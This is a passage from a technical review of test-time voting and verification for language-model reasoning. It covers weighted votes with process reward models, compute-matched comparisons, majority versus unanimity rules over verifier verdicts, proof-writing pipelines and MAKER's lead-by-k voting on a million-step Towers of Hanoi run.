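Fitted weights transferred reasonably well to other subjects. On questions from eleven fields, including law, history and chemistry, they averaged 58.8%, compared with 57.7% for raw weights and 54.6% for the plain vote. When Kuang and colleagues fitted the weights in one field and tested them in the others, the average was 58.2%.

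Applying the theorem more directly, by estimating $f_1$, $f_0$ and $g$ separately, usually did worse than the simple formula with one adjustable number. The best weights vary widely from question to question, and for most PRMs the estimate of $g$ was off by more than 0.2 on average. Kuang and colleagues then replaced the PRM scores with artificial ones that followed the same two distributions on every question. In that test the direct method averaged 57.1%, ahead of the simple formula at 55.8% and raw weights at 54.9%. The theorem seems sound where its assumptions hold, but real PRMs don't score different questions consistently enough to meet them.

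The solver can also supply the weights. When Kuang and colleagues used a solver's own confidence in its chains, raw weights scored 61.3%, the same as the plain vote, and fitted weights scored 62.0%. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* instead cuts each chain off partway, has the solver finish it again several times, and weights answers by how often they reappear. The paper proves that this improves on the plain vote when there are two possible answers and right answers reappear more often than wrong ones. An answer that first appears in a rewritten ending can also receive votes, which is impossible when a PRM only scores existing chains.

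### Votes that one more opinion can change

A verifier can change the outcome only if the vote is close enough, however good its weights are. Shu (2026), in *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution*, studied the simplest case. A solver writes seven chains, and Shu uses the answer key to mark each as a right or wrong vote. One vote from a second model, the verifier, then replaces one of the seven. This setup requires the answer key, so it can be used to study voting but not as a practical method.

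Replacing one vote can turn a 5 to 2 result into 4 to 3, but the winner stays the same. A single replacement can change the winner only when the contest was decided by one vote, however strongly the votes are correlated.

Let $s_3$ be the share of one-vote contests with three right votes, which the solver loses, and $s_4$ the share with four, which it wins. Let $v_3$ and $v_4$ be the verifier's accuracy in each. In a lost contest, the replacement helps if it removes one of the four wrong votes and the verifier is right. In a won contest, it does harm if it removes one of the four right votes and the verifier is wrong. The average change in accuracy is therefore

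$$G = \frac{4}{7}\bigl[s_3 v_3 - s_4(1-v_4)\bigr]$$

Shu tried two models in both roles on 190 of the harder MATH-500 problems, with several runs of each problem:

| | GPT-4o-mini solves, DeepSeek-V4-Flash verifies | Roles reversed |
|---|---|---|
| One-vote contests | 59 of 570 | 51 of 380 |
| Lost 3–4 | 33 | 13 |
| Won 4–3 | 26 | 38 |
| Verifier right in lost contests | 94% | 46% |
| Verifier right in won contests | 77% | 58% |
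| Change in accuracy in one-vote contests | +24.2 points | −11.2 points |

These changes apply only to the close contests. Across all runs, they amount to a gain of about 2.5 points and a loss of about 1.5 points.

With the roles reversed, the verifier was right in 55% of the close contests but still lowered accuracy, because the stronger solver's vote was already right in three quarters of them. In a smaller test on programming tasks, a verifier with an overall accuracy of 87% was right in only 36% of the close contests, and accuracy in those contests fell by 24.5 points. That result rests on just 14 contests from nine tasks, but it illustrates how a verifier's overall accuracy can be misleading, since most of it may come from questions where the vote was not close.

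The harm nearly vanished when Shu repeated the mathematics analysis with ordinary answer voting, where the verifier contributes its own answer. With roles reversed, the loss in contests that could change shrank from 11.2 points to 0.9, which is not statistically significant. The strong verifier still gained 15.0 points. A weak verifier's wrong answer is usually one that no chain gave, so it gets a single vote and loses. When votes are counted only as right or wrong, the same mistake adds a vote to the wrong side. A weak verifier is therefore a greater risk when yes-or-no verdicts are pooled than when its answer is added to a plurality vote.

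### Two meanings of a negative weight

Kuang and colleagues found that the best weights for low-scored chains are often negative, so each such chain counts against its own answer. This is expected with a good verifier. If wrong chains score 0.1 far more often than right ones do, that score is evidence against the chain's answer, and a second chain with the same answer and score adds to that evidence.

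In both of Kuang and colleagues' simple formulas, a chain's weight always rises with its PRM score, starting below zero. Shu instead describes their finding as a negative weight on the PRM itself, which would mean that the system trusts a chain less when the PRM scores it higher. Shu hypothesizes, without testing a PRM, that a PRM may share the solver's errors, so that voting against it cancels some of their common bias. This may apply to some verifier, but Kuang and colleagues' results don't require it.

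Negative weights can reverse the vote when the scores mostly reflect how hard a question is. Suppose all ten chains on a difficult question score 0.3, with eight reaching one answer and two reaching another. With log-odds weights centred on 0.5, the totals are −6.8 and −1.7, so the less popular answer wins even though every chain has the same score. Weighting by the raw scores would give the same winner as a plain vote.

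### When the plain vote beats the verifier's favourite

A verifier can do very well on a standard test and still be useless for choosing among chains on the same question. The usual measure is the probability that a randomly chosen right chain scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. In a test where half the questions are easy, with 95% of chains right, and half are hard, with 5% right, a verifier can reach 95% on this measure by giving every chain 0.9 on easy questions and 0.1 on hard ones. But all chains on the same question then have the same score, so best-of-n picks one at random. *Why Deterministic PRM Guidance Underperforms in Discrete Diffusion Reasoning* (2026) proves that the measure can be arbitrarily close to 100% while the top choice on each question is no better than random. A weighted vote with raw scores is safe in this case, because all chains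 on a question get equal weight and the result is the same as a plain vote.

Real PRMs are rarely this bad, but best-of-n often fails to beat the vote, as Zhang, Zheng and colleagues found with their first PRMs. On MATH-500, *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports 83.0% accuracy for selecting the chain with the highest minimum step score from Skywork-PRM-7B, against 86.8% for the plain vote. With a Qwen PRM, selection reached 87.4% and the vote 87.6%.

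A PRM helps less when the solver is already strong. *Is PRM Necessary?* (2025) finds that an outside PRM gives no gain over the plain vote for two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. On AIME 2025, QwQ-32B reached 76.7% accuracy with either method at every number of chains tried. When QwQ-32B scored its own chains, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 86.7% to 90.0%, but that is only one more correct answer out of 30.

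Results outside mathematics are mixed. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) compares PRM selection with a plain vote over eight chains on seven logic datasets. With chains from a Qwen model, PRM selection scored higher on six datasets and averaged 61.5%, against 54.0% for the vote. With chains from a Llama model, it scored higher on only three. The paper reports a higher Llama average for PRM selection, 59.1% against 57.4%, but the seven listed scores for the vote average 60.9%, which would make the vote's average higher.

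On medical exam questions, *MedPRMBench* (2026) reports that a weighted vote over 64 chains beat the plain vote by an average of 0.6 points for one solver and 0.4 for another. According to the paper, the PRM is too unreliable to pick a single chain. Gains this small justify scoring the chains only if the scoring takes very little compute.

### More chains or more checks

Most of these comparisons give both methods the same number of chains and ignore the cost of checking them. That cost is small for a PRM, which reads a chain once, and large for a verifier that writes out a critique. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared the plain vote with written checks at equal computation. If a system writes $S$ chains, checks each one $V$ times, and a check is $\lambda$ times as long as a chain, its cost in units of one chain is

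$$C = S(1 + \lambda V)$$

The trained verifier could write up to twice as much as the solver and checked each chain 32 times, so each checked chain took as much computation as 65 unchecked ones. When the methods were compared by number of chains, the verifier looked efficient because it matched the vote with a quarter as many. With equal computation, the vote did better until the budget became very large. Each figure below compares the computation used by best-of-n with written checks to that used by the plain vote at its best.

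| Solver and verifier | Test | To match the vote | To beat it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | 8× | 128× | 3.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | MATH | 64× | 512× | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MATH | 4× | 64× | 1.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | GPQA Diamond | – | 256× | 2.5% |
| QwQ-32B | AIME 2025 | 4× | 16× | 2.5% |

The smallest gains could be due to chance, as the GPQA test had 64 questions and the MATH test 128. Written checks helped more on harder problems. With Llama-3.1-8B, they nearly doubled the vote's accuracy on AIME 2024, but used 256 times the computation. Voting alone stops improving at around 128 chains, so any computation available beyond that point may as well go to checks.

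The best amount of checking also depends on the verifier. Singhi and colleagues found that a verifier trained for the task needed up to 16 times less computation than an untrained one to reach the same accuracy. They also estimated how to divide a computation budget $C$ between sampling chains and checking them. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best number of chains grew as $C^{0.57}$ and the best number of checks per chain as $C^{0.39}$, so 100 times the budget is best spent on about 14 times as many chains and six times as many checks of each.

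These experiments used the checks for best-of-n and not for a weighted vote. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, responded with a much cheaper verifier and kept the vote. Their verifier has 1.5 billion parameters and reads each solution once, without the long reasoning that precedes it. It gives the solution a single score and does not judge the steps separately. They also tried a rule that takes the mean score of an answer's chains and subtracts a penalty if few chains support it:

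$$\text{mean score of } a \;-\; 0.5\,\frac{\ln n}{n_a + 1}$$

where $n_a$ is the number of chains with answer $a$. In the example with eight chains at 0.3 and two at 0.9, the wrong answer gets 0.17 and the right one 0.52, so this rule also avoids the mistake that raw weights make. With 32 chains from a 32-billion-parameter solver, the results were:

| Test | Plain vote | Best-of-n | Weighted vote | Mean with penalty |
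|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 83.4% | 79.1% | 85.6% | 85.5% |
| AIME 2025 | 66.6% | 60.8% | 68.8% | 69.1% |
| LiveBench Math | 67.0% | 64.1% | 67.5% | 67.8% |
| GPQA | 63.5% | 63.9% | 65.0% | 65.6% |

Scoring the chains added 2% to the computation, less than generating one more chain would have added. On a single processor, scoring took 1.7 seconds, compared with almost 24 minutes for generating the chains. The gains over the plain vote are modest, at 0.5 to 2.5 points, but using the same 2% for extra sampling could not have produced them.

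The lower-compute verifier was more accurate on AIME 2025 than one that wrote out two checks per chain for any time limit below 22.5 minutes per problem. Its largest reported advantage was 15.3%, at 13.8 minutes, and this had fallen to 2.8% by 15.7 minutes. Above 22.5 minutes, the verifier that wrote out its checks was more accurate, in line with Singhi and colleagues' results.

Whether two methods use equal compute depends partly on which tokens are counted. Gupta and colleagues compared a step-checking filter with a vote over eight chains. The filter wrote about 44,800 tokens per question, roughly as many as eight chains. Its judges and other components also read about 71,600 tokens, because each call includes the question and earlier material. Counting those as well, the filter used as many tokens as 19 chains. A model reads tokens faster than it writes them, so the fair number of chains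 to compare against is probably between eight and 19, and the eight-chain vote may have used less compute than the filter.

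## Repeating the check: majority against unanimity among verdicts

A written check can take as much compute as a new chain, so it matters how much a second or a seventh check of the same chain adds. That depends on the rule for combining the verdicts. Ling and colleagues took the majority of three verdicts. Several recent systems that write mathematical proofs require unanimity instead, so a single objection is enough to reject a proof. One rule can raise a verifier's accuracy while the other lowers it.

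### What each rule does to the error rates

Suppose each of $n$ checks flags a flawed chain with probability $c$ and a sound one with probability $f$, independently of the others. Under the unanimity rule, the system rejects a chain unless all $n$ checks pass it. The catch rate and false alarm rate of the whole panel are then

$$C_{\text{any}} = 1-(1-c)^n, \qquad F_{\text{any}} = 1-(1-f)^n$$

Under majority rule with an odd number of checks, more than half of them must object:

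$$C_{\text{maj}} = \sum_{j=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{j} c^j (1-c)^{n-j}$$

The majority's false alarm rate is the same sum with $f$ in place of $c$. With seven checks that each catch a flaw 30% of the time and raise a false alarm 5% of the time, the results are:

| Objections needed to reject | Flawed chains caught | Sound chains rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unanimity rule) | 92% | 30% |
| 2 | 67% | 4% |
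| 3 | 35% | 0.4% |
| 4 (majority rule) | 13% | 0.02% |

Majority rule catches fewer flawed chains than a single check. If half of all chains are sound, 58% of those accepted by one check are sound. The unanimity rule raises this to 89%. Majority rule lowers it to 53%, only slightly above the 50% expected with no checking.

Majority rule works well when single checks are fairly good. If the catch rate $c$ is above one half and the false alarm rate $f$ is below it, adding checks improves both rates, by the same arithmetic as Condorcet's jury theorem. With $c$ at 80% and $f$ at 20%, a majority of seven catches 97% of flawed chains and rejects 3% of sound ones. The unanimity rule catches almost every flawed chain but rejects 79% of the sound ones.

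Whether majority rule or unanimity works better depends on both the catch rate and the false alarm rate. If flawed and sound chains are equally common, and accepting a flawed chain is as bad as rejecting a sound one, then with seven checks and a 5% false alarm rate, majority rule is better once the catch rate exceeds about 59%. This threshold is about 75% if the false alarm rate is 1%, and about 35% if it is 20%.

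Some other cutoff may beat both rules. Under the same conditions, the fewest mistakes come from rejecting a chain when the share of checks that object is above

$$\frac{\ln\frac{1-f}{1-c}}{\ln\frac{c}{f}+\ln\frac{1-f}{1-c}}$$

In the first example this is 0.146, or slightly more than one check in seven, so two objections is the best cutoff, although one does almost as well. The formula gives one half when a single check misses flaws as often as it raises false alarms. Many language-model verifiers miss flaws more often than they raise false alarms, which puts the best cutoff below one half. It should be lower still if accepting a flawed chain does more harm than rejecting a sound one.

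These calculations treat all flaws as equally easy to catch. Suppose instead that half of the flaws each have a 60% chance of being caught by each check, and the other half are never caught. The average is still 30%, but the unanimity rule catches 50% of flawed chains instead of 92%, while majority rule catches 36% instead of 13%. Such variation always makes the unanimity rule catch fewer flawed chains than the formula predicts from the average. Clustered false alarms also make the rule reject fewer sound chains than predicted, as they do with checks on separate steps.

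### Majority votes over verdicts in practice

Pandit and colleagues tried majority voting on Hard2Verify, which contains 1,860 graded steps from 200 solutions. They ran gpt-oss-20b at its low reasoning setting, sampled between 4 and 16 sets of verdicts for each solution, and took the majority verdict on each step. The score stayed close to the 59.7 of a single run, whereas one run at the high reasoning setting scored 70.9. They argue that checking steps is a sequential task, so one longer round of reasoning helps more than several short ones. But they tested only majority rule, which can't catch errors that most runs miss, so their result doesn't show that repeated checks are useless.

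A high catch rate doesn't guarantee that a majority vote will help. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, had GPT-5 judge 48 proofs that gpt-oss-120b wrote for two hard problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. All 48 contained critical errors, and GPT-5 passed seven of them, a catch rate of 85%. It still accepted flawed proofs under a majority vote of five verdicts, and also when the prompt included a correct solution. If all the flaws had been equally easy to catch, a majority of five would have passed only about one of the 48 proofs. GPT-5 probably made the same mistake on the same proofs each time.

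The largest reported drop comes from a study of simple algebra. Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026), in *Beyond the Answer Key*, gave verifiers worked solutions to equations such as $4x+7=2x-5$. Some solutions took an unusual route, such as doubling both sides first to get $8x+14=4x-10$. The verifiers had to say whether the final answer was right and whether every step was valid, and to identify the first faulty step, if any. Of the 1,080 unusual solutions, a third were fully correct, a third contained an error that led to a wrong answer, and a third contained an error but still stated the right answer.

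On these solutions, gpt-oss-20b judged the final answer correctly 76.30% of the time with a single run at temperature zero, but only 32.04% of the time with a majority of seven runs at a temperature of 0.3. This measures how well the model recognizes the right answer to a simple equation despite unfamiliar working, and a verifier that always said "right" would have scored 67%. Mazdarani and Toxtli conclude that voting reinforces a mistake that a model makes consistently. That may be part of the explanation, but they changed both the temperature and the number of runs. A consistent lean towards "wrong" would have improved the verdicts on wrong answers, but accuracy on those fell from 89% to 45%.

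Their results on whether every step is valid mostly fit the arithmetic better. The table gives the share of correct verdicts on unusual solutions.

| Verifier | Type of solution | One run | Majority of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned | Valid | 58% | 73% |
| Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned | Flawed, wrong answer | 88% | 91% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning, fine-tuned | Flawed, wrong answer | 35% | 0% |
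| gpt-oss-20b | Valid | 24% | 19% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Flawed, wrong answer | 72% | 46% |

In the first four rows, rates above one half rise and rates below one half fall. The last row is an exception that voting alone doesn't explain. These are single experiments, so the smaller differences may be noise.

Voting also raised the fine-tuned Qwen model's accuracy at locating the first faulty step from 44.9% to 81.7%. But votes on location can split among several steps. If three checks find no error and four each name a different step, "no error" wins the plurality even though most checks found an error. Splitting may be why gpt-oss-20b's votes on location found no faulty step in 96% of the valid solutions, while its votes on validity passed only 19% of them.

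### Pessimistic verification

In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) reject a solution if any of several checks finds an error, a rule they call "pessimistic verification". Their main test uses 300 proofs from IMO-GradingBench, a collection of human-graded solutions to problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Proofs are graded out of seven points, and the researchers counted only those with full marks as sound. Majority voting had almost no effect on the results, while the unanimity rule kept improving them as more checks were added.

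They compare three ways of arranging the checks. Simple repetition gives the verifier the whole proof $n$ times with the same instructions. Checking by chunks divides the proof into pieces of at most $k$ lines and runs one check on each piece. The verifier still receives the whole proof as context but is told to look for errors only in that piece.

The progressive method starts with one check of the whole proof. If that check finds nothing, the next round checks each half separately, then each quarter, and so on. It stops as soon as a round finds an error, so an obviously flawed proof costs only one check. With up to $n$ rounds, the largest possible number of checks is

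$$1+2+4+\dots+2^{n-1} = 2^n-1$$

A minimum chunk size keeps the pieces long enough to judge. With three rounds and a minimum of six lines, a 24-line proof gets at most seven checks: one of the whole proof, two of 12 lines each and four of six lines each.

With these settings, GPT-5-mini's balanced F1 on the 300 proofs rose from 0.780 for a single check to 0.849. Balanced F1 is calculated like a ProcessBench score, but from the catch rate and the share of sound proofs that pass. The catch rate rose from about 68% to 84%, and the false alarm rate from 8% to 14%.

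A comparison of costs gives the following figures, in which a token that the model reads counts as one eighth of a token that it writes:

| Verifier and method | Balanced F1 | Tokens per proof |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, one check | 0.78 | 2,976 |
| GPT-5-mini, 12 repeated checks | 0.87 | 35,676 |
| GPT-5-mini, progressive | 0.85 | 7,147 |
| Qwen3-30B, one check | 0.52 | 3,089 |
| Qwen3-30B, 12 repeated checks | 0.77 | 40,667 |
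| Qwen3-30B, progressive | 0.79 | 11,680 |

For GPT-5-mini, the progressive method gets most of the improvement with a fifth of the tokens. Part of the saving comes from stopping early, which simple repetition could also do. The 12 repeated checks used 12 times as many tokens as one check, so the researchers evidently ran all of them even after an objection. In the example with a catch rate of 30%, stopping at the first objection would reduce the average number of checks on a flawed chain from seven to about three.

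The table also shows that false alarms are far from independent. If GPT-5-mini had had the same 8% chance of wrongly flagging each sound proof on every check, only 38% of sound proofs would have passed all 12 checks, and balanced F1 could not have exceeded 0.56. A score of 0.87 requires at least 77% of them to pass. Most of the false alarms must therefore have occurred on a minority of the proofs labeled as sound.

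Checking a proof in smaller pieces can make a verifier reject too many sound proofs. Mahdavi and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b divide each of 429 contest proofs into steps, judge every step separately, and reject the proof if any step failed. The share of accepted proofs that were sound rose from 73.6% to 89.4%, but the share of sound proofs accepted fell from 78.5% to 36.4%. These figures imply that the share of flawed proofs rejected rose from about 92% to 99%, while the share of sound proofs rejected tripled from 21% to 64%. The verifier was already catching most flawed proofs, so giving it more chances to reject a proof could add little.

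Whether judging every step helps also depends on the model. Pandit and colleagues asked models either to name the first faulty step directly or to give a verdict on every step, and in the second case took the first step that failed as the answer. Judging every step raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 52.5 to 62.8 but lowered Seed-OSS-36B's from 45.2 to 33.6.

Huang and colleagues also used the checks to guide Gemini 3 Pro Preview as it worked on the six problems of IMO 2025. The model revised its proof after each rejection. In this experiment, a token read counts as one sixth of a token written.

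| Method | Score out of 42 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no checking | 13 | 129,000 |
| Revision with 12 repeated checks | 17 | 1,310,000 |
| Revision with progressive checks, up to four rounds | 22 | 985,000 |

The progressive version scored five points more than simple repetition while using three quarters of the tokens. But four of those five points come from a single problem, and the researchers report only one graded result per method. On problem 5, the solver scored four points with either kind of checking and six without it. The scores are also well below what was possible at the time. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, solved five of the same six problems with an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, though they ran their procedure several times.

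### Checking the objections

A unanimity rule is only as good as the objections it acts on. Huang and colleagues looked at proofs that the human graders had marked as sound but the progressive method had rejected, and sorted the objections by hand:

| Verifier | Objections reviewed | Nonsense | Minor errors | Real critical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 20 | 18 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
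| GPT-5 | 20 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8 |

With the stronger models, many supposed false alarms were errors that the graders had missed, so the benchmark underestimates these verifiers. If the sample is representative, about half of GPT-5-mini's 14% false alarm rate reflects mistakes in the labels. Almost all of Qwen3-30B's objections were nonsense, even though its balanced F1 had risen sharply. The review is small, and the researchers were judging the output of their own method. They also didn't check the proofs that passed for missed errors, which would count against the verifiers.

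One way to reduce nonsense objections is to compare the written reasons instead of counting verdicts. Mahdavi and colleagues found that at least one of several sampled judgments often identified the real mistake, so they had the model read all the judgments of a proof and choose the best one. This avoids the unanimity rule's main weakness, because the model can choose a better-argued approval over a baseless objection. In a test on 204 contest proofs, of the proofs gpt-oss-120b accepted, the share that were sound rose only from 46% to 54%, while the share of sound proofs it accepted fell from 99% to 91%.

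Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, combine both kinds of vote. Their verifier gives a proof a score of 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. To label new proofs for training without human graders, the system works as follows:

1. The verifier writes $n$ separate analyses of the proof, each with a score.
2. For every analysis that reports a problem, the model runs $m$ further checks on whether the problem is real. The analysis counts only if a majority of these checks confirm it.
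3. If at least $k$ confirmed analyses give the lowest score, the proof receives that score. If no check finds a confirmed problem, it receives 1. The system discards any other proof or sends it to a human expert.

With $k=1$, one confirmed objection is enough to mark a proof down, however many analyses found nothing wrong. The majority vote only decides whether an objection is real. Majority rule suits this task because, as Shao and colleagues point out, confirming a stated problem is easier than finding one, so each check is more likely to be right.

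Suppose the second vote confirms 90% of real objections and 20% of false ones. In the example with seven checks, each check then has a 27% chance of producing a confirmed objection if the proof is flawed and a 1% chance if it is sound. The system catches 89% of flawed proofs and rejects 7% of sound ones, compared with 92% and 30% without the second vote. Each objection requires $m$ more checks. In DeepSeekMath-V2's last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labeling entirely, and the researchers report that its labels agreed well with expert judgments.

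The instructions to the verifier can matter as much as the voting rule. Mahdavi and colleagues compared two prompts for gpt-oss-120b on the 204 proofs, using a majority of five verdicts for each. One tells the verifier to accept proofs that would earn at least five points out of seven. The other, from Huang and Yang's system, tells it to accept a proof only if every step is rigorously justified. Switching to the second prompt raised the share of accepted proofs that were sound from 46% to 94%, but cut the share of sound proofs that were accepted from 99% to 45%. Requiring a majority under a strict prompt can therefore reject more proofs than requiring unanimity under a lenient one.

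### Acceptance rules in systems that write proofs

In Huang and Yang's system, a model writes a solution and improves it once. A verifier then reports any problems as either critical errors, which break the argument, or justification gaps, where a claim may be true but isn't proved. An optional review removes mistaken complaints. The model then revises the solution, and the cycle repeats. The system accepts a solution only if it passes the verifier five times, and gives up if serious problems persist.

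Huang and Yang's system solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. Selecting the best of 32 ordinary attempts had earned the same models between 21% and 38% of the points. This comparison covers the whole system, including the revisions, so it doesn't isolate the effect of requiring five passes. Huang and Yang say that their verifier seldom misses critical errors and would probably catch a missed one if run a few more times, but they give no figures. GPT-5's seven mistaken approvals are a reason for caution, since a majority vote over five verdicts didn't correct them.

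Passing a fixed number of checks becomes weaker evidence that a proof is correct as the search gets longer. If each check catches a certain kind of flaw 30% of the time, a flawed proof has a 17% chance of passing five checks. Among 20 such proofs, the chance that at least one passes is 97%. A search that tries hundreds of proofs therefore needs a larger panel.

DeepSeekMath-V2's search starts with 64 proofs and runs 64 checks on each. It keeps the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and pairs each with eight of its analyses, favoring those that found problems. The model writes a revised proof from each pair. The search ends when a proof passes all 64 checks, or after 16 rounds. If each check has a 30% chance of catching a flaw, at least one of the 64 will almost certainly catch it, but if each has only a 5% chance, the flaw has a 3.8% chance of passing them all.

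Such a strict rule is practical only if false alarms are very rare or the system can revise a proof until it passes. If the checks are independent, a sound proof has at least a 90% chance of passing all 64 only when the false alarm rate is below 0.17%. DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, according to the experts who graded its proofs. Every problem it fully solved had a proof that passed every check.

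Direct measurements of different cutoffs come from NVIDIA. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, describe a system that scored 30 of 42 points at IMO 2026, one more than the gold-medal threshold. Two versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra model each check a proof eight times, and the system accepts it only if all 16 judgments give full marks. The researchers tested looser rules on 300 proofs, using a jury of three models from other companies to decide which were correct. The percentages they report correspond to these counts:

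| Full marks needed | Sound proofs accepted (of 123) | Flawed proofs accepted (of 177) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 16 | 23 | 2 |
| 14 of 16 | 50 | 30 |
| 12 of 16 | 85 | 45 |

Allowing two objections lets through 27 more sound proofs and 28 more flawed ones. The strict rule rejects 81% of the sound proofs, which would be poor for a grader. The test set has an unusually large share of difficult, high-scoring proofs, so these figures are useful for comparing the rules but don't show how often each rule errs on ordinary proofs.

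Moshkov and colleagues tolerate so many false alarms because accepting a flawed proof ends the search for a better one, while rejecting a sound proof usually wastes only time. The rejected proof keeps its high average score and remains available for revision, and the system can still submit it if no proof passes. False alarms do more harm in a system that overwrites the old version with each revision, and Huang and colleagues saw their solver spoil some correct solutions this way.

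This strictness takes a lot of computation. The NVIDIA system generated 707 million tokens before it had all six proofs it submitted, and 2.31 billion in total. A system that must answer quickly, or that can't revise its work, may do better with a looser rule.

Averaging is more useful when a system has to choose among proofs, because it doesn't need a cutoff for acceptance. Mahdavi and colleagues found that averaging more judgments improved the choice among eight proofs, up to about 32 judgments per proof. The NVIDIA system uses unanimity to decide when to stop searching, then picks among up to three finalists by averaging 48 new scores for each.

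Even the strictest rule passed two flawed proofs out of the 300. The jury gave one of them six points out of seven because of a minor formality. It gave the other zero because the argument relied on a symmetry that doesn't hold, and a counterexample disproves its conclusion. When the researchers added eight checks by the original Nemotron model, both proofs again received full marks. No rule for combining the 24 verdicts could have rejected either proof without also rejecting every other proof with a perfect record.

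## Voting on intermediate steps

Voting on finished chains comes too late to keep an early mistake from affecting later steps. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports that voting over complete runs of an agent, a model that carries out a series of actions, added at most two percentage points. An early wrong action usually led to a wrong answer, and other runs often made the same mistake. One alternative is to vote on each step and have the model continue only from the winner.

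### Lead-by-k voting on the Towers of Hanoi

MAKER, the system from Meyerson and colleagues that samples each step until one candidate leads by $k$ votes, takes this idea to an extreme. They tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $D$ disks takes $2^D-1$ moves, which is 1,048,575 moves for 20 disks.

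For every move, MAKER gives a language model the current position, the previous move and a rule for choosing the next one. If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, the model should move the smallest disk to the next peg in a fixed cycle. Otherwise, it should make the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. The model replies with a move and the resulting position, and two replies count as votes for the same candidate only if both parts match exactly.

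MAKER also discards replies that show "red flags" and samples new ones. A reply fails if it is longer than 750 tokens or breaks the required format, for example by listing a position that doesn't contain each of the 20 disks exactly once.

### The success formula

Suppose each vote is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and all wrong votes go to one alternative. The last assumption is the worst case for a given $p$, since wrong votes are easier to outvote when they are split among several alternatives.

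If the correct candidate wins after $w$ wrong votes, it has $w+k$ votes, and any particular order of those votes has probability $p^{w+k}(1-p)^w$. Now swap every vote. The result is a race that the wrong candidate wins, with probability $p^w(1-p)^{w+k}$. The first race is $\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^k$ times as likely as the second, whatever $w$ is. Every race the correct candidate wins has exactly one such mirror image, so this ratio gives the overall odds that the vote picks the correct step. The probability is therefore

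$$P(\text{step correct}) = \frac{p^k}{p^k+(1-p)^k}$$

and a task with $s$ steps succeeds with probability

$$P(\text{all correct}) = \left(1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-s}$$

At 99% accuracy per vote, the odds in favor of the correct step are $99^k$ to 1. For the 20-disk puzzle this gives:

| Lead required | Odds that a step is correct | Chance of no error in 1,048,575 steps | Average votes per step |
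|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 to 1 | practically 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 9,801 to 1 | practically 0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 970,299 to 1 | 34% | 3.1 |
| 4 | about 96 million to 1 | 99% | 4.1 |

Increasing the lead from three to four requires a third more votes and nearly triples the chance of success. The lead needed for a given reliability grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only a slightly larger lead.

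Small steps matter because replies must match in full to count as votes for the same answer. If each move is correct with probability $p$, a reply covering $m$ moves is completely right with probability $p^m$. Meyerson and colleagues show that, for a fixed lead, the cost rises by a factor of $1/p^{m-1}$. At 99% accuracy per move, this factor is 2.7 for replies of 100 moves and about 23,000 for replies of 1,000.

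### The million-step run

The researchers used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length before answering, with a lead of three. They had estimated the model's error rate beforehand and aimed for a 95% chance of success. By the formula, a lead of three gives at least that chance if fewer than about 0.36% of votes are wrong, though the table suggests it would probably fail at 99% accuracy. MAKER completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

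The run needed at least 3.1 million replies, and the first three votes on each move accounted for nearly all the cost. The researchers estimate that using gpt-4.1-mini saved thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models they considered. The open model gpt-oss-20b would have been even cheaper, but they found its hosting service less reliable.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, which was only roughly true. In two trial runs over the same 10,000 moves, no move was wrong in both. In the full run, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than independence predicts, particularly when the researchers allowed long replies and repaired faulty formatting. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Discarding the long replies hardly changed average accuracy because they were rare, but discarding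 both long and badly formatted replies removed some of the repeated errors.

One move took 18 votes to decide. The model sometimes read a peg's list of disks from the wrong end and concluded that disk 13 should move. Two wrong candidates contained this move, but one put disk 13 at the start of the list and the other at the end, so they counted as different and split the vote. The correct candidate won. Requiring the full position to match gave some protection against a shared error, though only by luck.

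Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a few lines of code can solve this puzzle. They wanted to test whether a model can carry out a known procedure reliably. The puzzle suits that purpose because the steps are known in advance, a program can compare replies, and the correct move is nearly always the most common one. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) finds that models' failures on a version of this puzzle are consistent with a build-up of small random errors, the kind that voting removes.

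### When the wrong step is the most common

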